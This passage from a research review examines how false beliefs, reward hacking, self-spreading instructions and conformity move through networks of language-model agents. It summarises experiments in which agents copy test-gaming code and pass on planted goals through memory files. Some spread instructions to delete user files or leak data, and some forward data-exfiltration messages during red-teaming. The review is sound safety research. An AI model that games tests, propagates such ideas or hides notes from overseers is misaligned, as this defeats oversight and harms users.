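The same networks gave different results when the content or the model changed. When the attacker promoted stereotypes instead of false facts, the other agents rejected them at least 99.8% of the time in all five networks. When Claude 3 Haiku replaced GPT-4o-mini on the factual questions, final accuracy fell by 56 points to 29% in the chain, and it fell to 9% in the star. About 15 points of the chain's 56-point gap existed before the agents exchanged messages. By comparison, switching from the chain to the star with GPT-4o-mini lowered final accuracy by 17 points.

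### When agents share a web

A later experiment with a similar design, run by a different group from NetSafe's, found even smaller differences between graphs. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used six agents, one of them a liar, and ten rounds. They tested ten models on 540 invented claims, such as a pop group gaining a member who doesn't exist.

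For nine of the ten models, the final share of honest agents that accepted a claim varied by less than five percentage points across an all-to-all network, a binary tree and a network of two communities. For Claude Opus 5, it ranged from 34% to 47%. Acceptance differed far more between models, with averages from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for Qwen3-32B. Almost no model accepted the claims when asked directly, so testing one agent alone would have given little warning.

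These agents could also publish articles on a simulated web that they all searched. Agents running Qwen3-8B accepted 85% of claims when they had only the web and 28% when they had only other agents' messages. The web connected all the agents to each other, whatever the graph. The finding that the graph offers little protection therefore applies to agents with a common source, and is much weaker evidence about agents that can only send messages.

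### Links that carry corrections

In the model by Niu and colleagues, agents recover from errors on their own, and links spread only errors. Real coworkers can also talk one another out of a mistake, so an extra link can both spread errors and help correct them.

In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) adapted the NetSafe attack to a film recommendation system. Language model agents represented 100 users and the films they rated, and each interaction updated the memories of both. A quarter of the agents spread a planted idea. Newer models were harder to mislead. When users considered more films per turn, more film agents ended up contaminated, but contamination among user agents did not rise consistently. Hu and colleagues suggest that extra contacts expose agents to sound information as well as to the attack.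 The evidence is not conclusive, because changing the number of films also changed the prompt and the ranking task.

They wrote down a model in which both infection and recovery depend on contacts. Simplified to one kind of agent, its early reproduction number is

R = βk / (γk + r),

where β is the rate at which a mistaken contact converts a clean agent, γ is the rate at which a clean contact corrects a mistaken one, and r is the rate at which agents recover on their own. Extra links still increase R, but it levels off at β/γ. If β is 0.3, γ is 0.2 and r is 0.4, R is 0.75 at degree 2, 1.07 at degree 5 and never more than 1.5. If clean contacts are more persuasive than mistaken ones, so that γ exceeds β, R stays below 1 however many links the operator adds.

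Hu and colleagues' simplified version of their full model ranked the tested configurations with uneven success, so it is more useful as an explanation than as a forecasting tool. To make forecasts, an operator would have to measure how strongly particular agents influence one another, both toward correct answers and toward wrong ones. Debates run by Becker and colleagues suggest that these two influences can differ a great deal. On commonsense questions, one correctly informed agent in a group of three produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of informing all three, while one misinformed agent produced only 25% to 28% of the harm of misinforming all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and for one of the three models it disappeared.

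## Cheating in networks of 256 coding agents

Agents can pass on rule-breaking as well as false claims. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how this happens. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. The experiments covered about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. One experiment compared networks of two shapes.

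### A test that honest code cannot pass

The programming problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a collection built to measure cheating. Each problem has a written specification and a set of tests, which compare the program's output with expected values. *ImpossibleBench* used a language model to change one expected value so that it contradicted the specification. For example, a test of a function that identifies prime numbers might require it to report that 7 is not prime. A correct program fails that test, so a program that passes every test has almost certainly broken the specification, perhaps by giving the wrong answer for that one input.

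Vaid told every agent not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write ABORT with an explanation if the task was impossible. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed one test, or abort and explain the fault. Instructions like these have a large effect. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on a related set of problems from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. On larger software tasks, letting the model stop and ask for human help reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%.

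In Vaid's team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. In most versions, software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

A program flagged suspicious submissions. Language models then read every flagged submission and a tenth of the rest, without being told the experimental condition. In most experiments, a submission counted as cheating only if the program flagged it and a language model also classified it as cheating. A general formula that happened to fit the faulty test counted as honest.

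### The response to one cheat and to three

Among agents running gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Cheating occurred in 30 of 68 single agents given that sentence and 4 of 68 team agents not given it, which shows that the first cheats did not require contact with another cheater.

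In these teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat later cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record and measured how three models responded.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

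These averages show no sign of reinforcement. If each cheat had an independent chance of persuading the agent, three cheats would make 89% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheat, based on the first two columns, but only 68% did. One cheat may be enough to persuade an agent on some problems, while no number is enough on others.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If it behaved the same way on a network, a planted cheat would not spread, whatever the graph.

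How an agent encounters a cheat also matters. In the first experiment, showing single agents unattributed cheating code raised the number that cheated only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no difference. Who wrote the code may partly explain these results, because in another comparison agents copied other agents' cheats in 48 of 84 cases but copied the experimenters' cheats in only 11 of 84.

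### Labels and warnings

Vaid expected agents to copy a cheat because it had been approved, so several experiments changed the label on the same cheat. Nearly every agent copied an accepted cheat, but most also copied one labelled rejected. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

Careful review did not prevent copying either. When an AI reviewer read the code instead of relying on the tests, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labelled rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated.

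Two things probably contribute to the copying. First, agents may treat an accepted label as permission. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and the sentence about acceptance was enough to make single agents cheat. Second, the record shows agents how to cheat, because it includes code that passes a test every honest solution fails. Agents can still see that code when the label says it was rejected, even though they no longer have the apparent permission to copy it.

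A note in the record that the test was faulty reduced copying of an accepted cheat by different amounts across models. Copying fell by about half in gpt-4.1 (86% to 44%) and gpt-5.6-terra (61% to 32%), but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when nobody had accepted the cheat. In one experiment with unlabelled submissions, a chat message identifying the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. A message in which the cheater recommended the cheat had no effect. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

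Repeating the warning also reduced cheating. With one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But copying barely changed when an honest agent's decision to abort appeared as a note in a record where the cheat had been accepted.

Vaid uses these results to interpret *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2026), in which agents reported a cheat to the group but lacked the tools to stop it spreading. Vaid's explanation is that a warning loses most of its effect once the system has accepted the cheat. This may be one reason the cheat spread, but an experiment on small coding teams cannot show what caused the spread in a different system.

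### Twelve networks

For the network experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code, and the other 191 agents were free to choose whether to cheat.

The clustered networks were triangular grids that wrapped around at the borders, so every agent had the same surroundings. Six of the 15 pairs of an agent's neighbours were linked, giving a clustering of 0.4. Vaid made the random networks by reshuffling the links, so an agent's neighbours were seldom linked to each other. The planted honest agents stayed silent in some networks and posted warnings about the faulty test in others.

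Eight of the networks worked on one problem and four on another. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents gave warnings, the share was 12% at the end.

Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. These figures average 30%, so they probably describe the last round in the networks without warnings, in which case each comes from only two networks. Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference. Banerjee and Moghaddas found the opposite for beliefs about the weather, which spread further in clustered networks. More cheating in random networks would make sense for a model that often cheats after seeing a single cheat, because long ties speed up simple contagion, but the gap could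 also be due to chance.

On the second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated. The planted agent still cheated in every round, so its neighbours had up to 96 chances to copy it across the four networks. Only the programming problem had changed, while the model, the rules and the two network shapes stayed the same. An operator who tested only the second problem would have concluded that cheating does not spread on these networks.

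Changing the shape of the network moved the final share by about 8 percentage points, adding warnings moved it by 18, and changing the problem eliminated cheating. The graph alone was therefore not enough to predict the outcome in this experiment. These comparisons do not establish a general ranking of the three factors, because two similar problems could have produced similar results and a more extreme pair of graphs could have produced a larger gap.

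### How much of the cheating spread

Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. In the first round, 11% of the agents cheated, or about 21 in each network, but at most six could have seen the planted cheat, so at least 15 must have cheated for some other reason.

The shape of the grid also limits how far a planted cheat can spread. If the cheat moves one link per round, it can reach at most 60 other positions in four rounds, and about 45 of those would hold agents free to choose. Even if every agent copied the cheat as soon as it appeared, that would be just under 24% of all agents free to choose. If 26% is the share in the last round, the planted cheat cannot account for all of it.

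Vaid ran another experiment to find out why. Only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record, so team size was not the cause. But when the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when it was empty. Agents may learn from these failures that correct code will not pass. If so, a link to an honest agent can encourage cheating, contrary to the usual assumption that only links to adopters do.

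Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. This gap alone does not show that cheating spread, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours. In the first round without warnings, at least 8% of the agents with no cheating neighbour must have cheated, so the 2% figure probably also includes networks with warnings or the second problem. Combining networks with much cheating and networks with little would create a gap between the two groups even if no agent copied its neighbours. The experiments that planted cheats in only some records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

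### A different ranking of models

In Vaid's experiments, accepted cheats influenced every OpenAI model and never influenced Claude Opus 5.5. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) report a different pattern in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained two small open models until both routinely manipulated the testing process. They then showed 14 other models code that these two had written for earlier tasks, and described it as teammates' work that had passed the tests.

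The table shows how often five of the models cheated on a new task after reading 3, 5 or 10 examples from the more influential source.

| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 74% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they tested different versions of the models. They also used different kinds of cheats and different instructions. Vaid explicitly prohibited cheating, while Hu and colleagues' prompt did not mention it. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can have a low cheating rate because it is unable to carry out a cheat, not only because it is unwilling. Inability probably does not explain the low rate of Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every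 time.

Even GPT-5.5 sometimes cheated after a failed first attempt, which a test limited to one attempt would have missed. When it received the test output and further attempts, it cheated in 15% of these cases after reading three examples and in 25% after reading ten.

### Growth and decay along the same chain

Hu and colleagues also tested chains of six coders, all running the same model. Each coder read a sample of the previous coder's passing submissions and then wrote its own. Only the first coder had contact with the original source.

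Suppose a small share x of the passing submissions are cheats and each coder reads k of them. The chance that it sees exactly one cheat is about kx. If a coder that sees one cheat copies it with probability θ, the chance that its own submission is a cheat is about kθx. Only passing submissions move on to the next coder, and without any cheats in view a coder passes with probability u. The next share of cheats is therefore about kθx/u, which means that it changes at each step by a factor of

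R = kθ / u.

For example, if k is 5 and θ is 0.1, cheating grows when coders can pass only 30% of tasks (R is about 1.7) and dies out when they can pass 80% (R is about 0.6), because hard tasks produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. This R measures how the share of cheating work changes from one step to the next, so it can be above 1 on a one-way chain, where the eigenvalue that Niu and colleagues used is zero.

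For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimated R was above 1 only on hard tasks where the cheating code came with comments that justified it. There it was 3.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.3. It was below 1 on hard tasks without such comments, and on the full set of tasks with or without them. The chains grew or shrank accordingly. Comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive along the hard-task chains, so the adoption rule changed as the cheat spread.

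Hu and colleagues then mixed honest solutions into the hard-task chains. Their formula predicted that cheating would stop growing when the added solutions made up about 53% of the candidate submissions. Cheating grew with no added solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. The formula predicted this well even though the graph stayed the same, but it needed measurements from the same model and kind of task, including code from an earlier run of the chain.

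Rejection probably did so little in Vaid's experiments because other agents could still read the rejected code. Under the formula, if a reviewer withholds the submissions it rejects, R is multiplied by the acceptance rate for cheats divided by the acceptance rate for other passing work. With an R of 3.4, cheating would stop growing if cheats were accepted less than 29% as often as other passing work. Vaid's reviewer was far better at spotting cheats than this requires.

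### When agents have already decided or do not talk

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found much weaker effects on similar tasks. They put 1,260 agents, running seven models, into teams of three. A scripted fourth member reported that it had cheated, reported that it had left the faulty test failing, or wrote nothing. Across all models, 66% of agents cheated after the cheater's message, 63% after no message and 56% after the honest message.

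The averages combine three models that responded very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, as in Vaid's study. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, whatever the fourth member wrote. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time after silence, 98% after the cheater's message and 45% after the honest one. The honest message changed DeepSeek's rate by 33 percentage points and the cheater's by 20, so an honest colleague can influence agents like this more than a dishonest one.

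GPT-5.6 Sol had usually decided whether to cheat before the message arrived. In 86% of cases, its code already passed the faulty test on the first run, and it never opened the chat to read the message. Ozer and colleagues also pressured the agents with instructions that described three failed attempts and criticism from the team lead. They prohibited changes to the test file but did not explicitly forbid code written for one test input. If every agent in a network cheated under these conditions, the result would look like a complete cascade even if no agent had influenced another.

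They found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the three live agents, although a shared chat connected them all. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything. In Vaid's teams, software added every submission to the record, so a cheat reached the other agents whether or not its author chose to share it. Both networks had all-to-all links, but Vaid's carried every agent's work, while the shared chat carried very little.

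All these experiments involve code and tests, and other kinds of rule-breaking may spread less easily. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 models to choose a supplier under an environmental rule that made the permitted suppliers almost twice as expensive. Learning that another company's violation had gone unpunished significantly reduced compliance in only two models. Learning of another company's fine had a larger effect, raising compliance from 8% to 92% in one model when penalties were otherwise weak.

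Vaid's experiments used a planted cheater, so they also don't show how often a cheat would reach agents willing to copy it in practice. In the experiments, chance determined which agents saw a cheat, but in real systems agents may go looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which agents used exploits that others had suggested on a message board. They probably would not have found the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much cheating the board caused.

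## Ideas that agents pass on to one another

In Vaid's networks, a cheat reached other agents without any effort by its author, but many ideas spread only if the agents that hold them pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on, much as a chain letter leads its readers to copy it. At each step, a listener must accept the idea and then transmit it to another agent, and the adoption rule covers only acceptance.

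### Six agents on one coding project

In one setting, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. Five had programming tasks, common files and a private memory file. The sixth could only send direct messages, and its system prompt (its standing instructions) gave it an idea and the aim of spreading it. The idea was one of four. Two were mostly harmless: protecting whales and improving the treatment of AI systems. The other two were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should rule over humans. A language model scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy, counted as adoption.

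In a fully connected network, where the first agent could message all the others, the idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune to it, but the idea of AI welfare did spread among them. Changing either the model or the idea could therefore determine whether an idea spread at all, even when the network stayed the same. The three immune models may still be susceptible to other messages promoting AI supremacy, because Papadopoulos and colleagues developed the harmful messages on Gemini 3 Flash, and a message developed on another model might have worked better on that model.

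Agents that adopted an idea in a memory file did not always take serious action. Gemini agents that took up AI supremacy often wrote files meant to preserve or spread it, but they sent a command to their cloud hosting service in only one of 20 trials.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also changed the network so that the first agent could message only one other agent, which could message the rest. Adoption fell sharply. A bottleneck alone would probably not have had so large an effect. Suppose the first agent persuades each agent it messages 80% of the time. On the fully connected network, 80% of the others adopt on average. With an intermediary that is just as persuasive, the average is (0.8 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8) / 5, or 67%, ignoring any further spread among the last four agents. If the intermediary persuades each of them only 10% of the time, the average falls to 22%.

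Most of the failures occurred at the second step, after the intermediary. The messages had been selected for their success on the fully connected network, where the first agent did much of the persuading itself, so they could succeed even if they did little to make listeners good at passing the idea on. Topology had a large effect here, but an operator could not have worked out how large without knowing how well a new adopter passes on the idea.

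### The 1/p rule

To study longer routes, Papadopoulos and colleagues set up a chain of brief meetings. Two agents exchange messages for ten turns each, and then software wipes their conversation but keeps their files. Each agent can edit one of these files, its identity file, which software copies into its system prompt whenever it starts up. Agents that have adopted the idea then meet a new batch that has never encountered it, and the process repeats.

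Let p be the chance that a meeting transmits the idea. If each adopter meets m agents that do not have it, the reproduction number is

R = m × p.

Suppose each adopter of an idea meets m agents that lack it, and each of those agents adopts it with probability p. Each adopter then produces mp new adopters on average, and the idea can grow if mp is above 1, which means m must be greater than 1/p. With p at 0.5, each adopter must meet more than two such agents, and with p at 0.1, more than ten. The rule assumes a simple contagion, in which each meeting has an independent chance of passing on the idea. In a clustered network, adopters soon start meeting one another, so an agent with ten contacts may meet far fewer than ten agents that lack the idea.

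Four of the ideas tested in the chain were instructions for specific actions: saving an advertisement, secretly labeling other people's code, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those running Gemini 3 Flash. How well they spread depended on where the agent that adopted them had stored them.

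| Agent passing on the idea | Transmitted | Adopter failed to pass it on | Listener did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later adopter, idea in the identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later adopter, idea in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

By the 1/p rule, an idea kept in the identity file can grow if each adopter has two suitable meetings, while an idea kept elsewhere needs six. Most of the gap comes from adopters that never raised the subject. When adopters did raise it, their listeners took it up 71% of the time if the adopter kept the idea in its identity file and about 55% of the time if it kept the idea elsewhere. An operator who tested only how readily agents accept a message would have missed the main difference. The overall p was about 0.5 because 88% of the later attempts came from agents with the idea in their identity file.

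### When the message changes on the way

The 1/p rule gives a forecast only if p stays the same from one meeting to the next. p may change because agents often reword an idea or combine it with their existing instructions. After several meetings, one message about American dominance had become a remark about depending on a common type of computer hardware and operating system. A message about AI welfare lost its position on rights and kept little more than the custom of recognising the next agent and passing that custom on.

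In some of these chains, the share of agents that adopted and transmitted something stayed steady while support for the original ideology faded. The rule could therefore correctly predict a cascade and still mislead an operator about what would spread. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used unrelated words to plant a bias in one agent in a network of six. The bias also weakened as it spread, but more gently, and it persisted throughout the network on both topologies they tested.

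Suppose each adopter meets three new agents, and the probability p that each of them adopts the idea falls from 0.5 at the first step to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 at the next three. Starting from one agent, the average number of new adopters is 1.5, then 1.8, then 1.6, then just under 1. The number still rises at the second step, although p has already begun to fall. A forecast that kept p at 0.5 would give about five new adopters at the fourth step.

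Changes can also make an idea more contagious. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action ideas through 20 successive meetings, deleting everything except the identity file each time. All four survived, but two gradually accumulated changes, and some of the altered versions spread better than the originals in a later comparison. A version that persuades more agents is copied more often, so repeated transmission favors it even if no agent intends to improve it. A test of one or two steps could therefore overestimate or underestimate p.

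### Instructions, tasks and a short warning

The same chain gave very different results when only the model or the instructions changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first agent refused to follow the idea in its own identity file, deleted it and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its identity file was blank. GPT-5.4 had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding team but was about as susceptible to the action ideas as Claude Haiku 4.5, so immunity to one idea is weak evidence of immunity to another. Harmful content generally spread less well, but there were exceptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents never passed on a harmful ideology in the chain, but they did pass on the instruction to delete a user's files when the message presented this as tidying up. An instruction to leak secrets failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

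Agents with a blank identity were the most susceptible. A colourful persona gave no reliable protection, and one agent playing a pirate accepted the installation script while staying in character. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mostly because adopters became occupied with leftover project files and did not mention the idea. Telling agents that they were on a social network also helped, by making them more suspicious of what they read.

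A short warning worked best. It described self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. In the main comparison, it stopped the action ideas completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested more than 150 new messages designed to overcome it, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one step. Warned agents sometimes persuaded the agent they met to remove the idea from its files. The warnings in Vaid's coding experiments were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. One difference is that the ideas Papadopoulos and colleagues tested had to include an explicit request to pass them on, which made them easy to recognise, whereas a cheat needs no such request. A subtler idea might get past the warning.

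The warning can stop growth without reaching every agent. If p is 0.5 and each adopter meets five agents at random, R is 2.5. Protecting a share w of the agents reduces R to 2.5 × (1 − w), which is below 1 when w exceeds 60%.

A network may produce no cascade even when every agent can reach every other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, any agent can read any post. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts, after removing a large spam campaign, and found roughly 2,000 apparent attempts to start a self-spreading idea. None showed clear evidence of passing from agent to agent over several steps. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted on a regular schedule produced most of the activity, and when those accounts stopped, the other agents soon did too. The search relied on keywords, so it could have missed subtler ideas. But in a local imitation of the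 site, no idea that relied on posts alone got past the first agent either, partly because unrelated posts diluted what that agent wrote next.

### Files and memory as hidden links

In the chain of meetings, an idea outlasts a conversation only because the agent has written it down. Like other shared stores, files can also connect agents that never exchange a message, even when one agent finishes before the other starts.

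In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a route works. They gave an agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it could not act on in its current session, for example because it lacked a permission. They then started a second agent with ordinary instructions, an unrelated task, the first agent's memory and the means to carry out the goal. Across ten models and 20 scenarios, the first agent stored the goal and the second acted on it in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the first agent's prompt described only its values and did not state the goal, and zero when both agents had ordinary prompts. The researchers supplied the goals through prompts, so these figures do not measure how often an agent would form such a goal itself.

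In most of the cases followed for longer, the goal remained effective through 100 sessions of unrelated work, even as other notes accumulated. In one case, an agent in the eleventh session added a note calling the goal malicious, and later agents stopped acting on it, so memory can preserve corrections as well as errors.

Without the memory tool, the agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, and a later agent acted on it in 11% of runs. Software loads memory automatically, but a later agent has to find and open an ordinary file, and most attempts failed at this step. In the chain of meetings, the identity file also had the advantage over other files of being loaded automatically.

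Notes can also carry a goal from one model to a different one. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in two of eight runs when it had to write the note itself, but in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written it. Testing each model only with copies of itself would have understated the risk in a mixed network.

Das and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which agents in separate evaluation runs at OpenAI left notes for one another in an internal package registry, a store of software components. A graph of the messages between those agents would have shown no links. To include such routes, an analyst would need to give each session its own node and add a link from one session to a later one whenever the later session reads something the earlier one wrote. Only part of that graph exists before the agents start, because they choose what to write and which files to open.

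### A live network at Microsoft

Agents can also choose whom to contact. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, had been posting, trading and messaging for weeks. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. The researchers sent one agent a message with instructions to disclose private data and forward the message to another agent of its choice.

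The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. It used over 100 model calls and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. The directory let any agent contact any other, and the loop formed only as the agents chose their targets. Each agent forwarded the message to just one other, so it could not spread along several paths at once, and it reached everyone only because every agent complied. With a 50% chance of compliance at each step, it would have reached all six about 3% of the time. This demonstration involved one small group, so it does not establish how often agents in general would comply.

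In another test, an attacker undermined the protection agents get from requiring several sources. The attacker used three accounts, which contacted an agent separately and cited one another as confirmation. Many agents accepted this and disclosed information, and one added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. A graph would show three contacts where there was only one source, so a claim that needs reinforcement could spread from a single attacker. Microsoft Research also found that an agent could conceal a source by accident. When the attacker asked an agent to collect information from a colleague, the agent rewrote the request as its own, so the colleague couldn't tell where it came from.

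Resistance to the attacks spread over the same platform. After the attacks prompted a discussion, one agent's statement about protecting privacy became a top post. Other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Response curves measured before that post would have overestimated how far the same attacks could spread afterwards.

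## Groups that lock into an opinion

When every agent sees every other, all groups of the same size have the same graph, so the graph can't explain any difference in how they end up. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied such groups in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* and found that a group can settle on the opinion its members favour or on the opposite one, depending on how it started.

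### Fifty agents and two opinions

Each group had 50 agents, all copies of one model, and each agent supported one of two opinions. At every step, software picked an agent at random and showed it a list of the other 49 agents and their opinions. The agent had to reply with the opinion it would support. It had no memory of earlier steps, including its own previous opinion. The software shuffled the list and renamed the agents each time, so only the number of agents supporting each opinion carried over from one step to the next.

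De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, and six were everyday choices such as tea or coffee. One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between these two, they always settled on gender self-identification. When only 20% of the agents supported it at the start, some runs ended with nearly everyone for it and others with nearly everyone against it. When 10% supported it, almost every run ended against it.

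Changing the opinions or the model removed this dependence on the starting point. Gemma groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" always settled on renewable energy. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B moved towards gender self-identification from every starting point.

De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for cases where a group settles on a different opinion from the one it would reach if it started evenly split. The term does not imply that the group's final opinion is wrong or conflicts with human values.

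### Conformity against bias

Let m be the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 when everyone supports A, −1 when everyone supports B and 0 when the group is evenly split. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chooses A closely follows

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. The formula adds 1 and halves the result to get a probability, which makes it a response curve with two adjustable numbers.

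The first number, β, measures conformity. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β rises, a small majority has a larger effect. The second, h, measures the agent's bias and is positive if the agent favours A. A majority of size h for B cancels this bias and leaves the agent undecided. That majority is a 55 to 45 split for B when h is 0.1, and a 70 to 30 split when h is 0.4.

The table shows the chance that an agent chooses A when β is 2.

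| Agents already supporting A | Weak bias, h = 0.1 | Strong bias, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 6% | 17% |
| 30% | 23% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |

When 10% of the group supports A, weakly biased agents choose it 6% of the time, so support shrinks even though every agent favours A. Strongly biased agents choose it 17% of the time, so support grows.

### How much bias frees a group

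On average, support stops changing when the share of agents choosing A equals the share already supporting it. Since m equals 2P − 1, this happens when

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Suppose the agents favour A, so h is positive. If conformity is strong and the bias is weak, the equation has three solutions: a lasting majority for A, a lasting majority for B, and a tipping point between them. The group is then bistable. As h increases, the majority for B and the tipping point move closer together until they merge and disappear.

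At the moment they merge, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, so both have a slope of 1. The curve's slope at a solution is β(1 − m²). Setting this to 1 gives m = −s, where s = √(1 − 1/β). Putting −s back into the equation gives −s = tanh[β(h − s)], and solving for h gives the boundary:

|h| = s − artanh(s)/β.

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh, and |h| is the strength of the bias, whichever opinion it favors. A group can stay locked into the opinion opposite its bias only if β is above 1 and |h| is below this limit.

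With β at 2, s is about 0.707 and artanh(s) about 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A group with h = 0.1 is below the limit, so it can stay trapped with about 97% of its agents supporting the opinion they disfavour. It tends to end up there if fewer than about 40% support the favoured opinion at the start. A group with h = 0.4 is above the limit and returns to its favoured opinion from any start. Chance would eventually free a trapped group of any finite size, but a large group usually stays trapped for an extremely long time.

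### How often the trap exists

By this formula, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B conformed less, so fewer pairs could trap them. These percentages depend on which 100 pairs the researchers chose, so they do not measure how often a group would be at risk in practice.

To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues picked 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten simulations of each. Every simulation started with 95% of the agents supporting the opinion that the model disfavoured. Groups inside the boundary generally stayed there, while groups outside it returned to the favoured opinion. The agents had no memory and could not recognise one another, so little except the count could affect their choices. In such a simple setting, the response curve and the starting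 count are almost enough to predict the outcome.

Rewording the prompt's introduction kept the curve's general shape but changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary. An operator could therefore create or remove a trap by rewording a prompt, without changing the network's topology.

### Stubborn agents and hysteresis

Outside influence can also move a group into the trap. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary agents and later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents turned the group against its favoured opinion, and the group did not switch back after they were removed. On a pair about renewable energy, the group returned to its favoured opinion even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents.

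The formula can also predict how many stubborn agents it takes to change a group's opinion. Suppose 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1 all support their favoured opinion, A. Ignoring chance, it takes 15 stubborn supporters of B to switch them to B. Removing those 15 afterwards does not switch the group back. An operator would need to add six stubborn supporters of A, which could also be removed once the group had returned to A.

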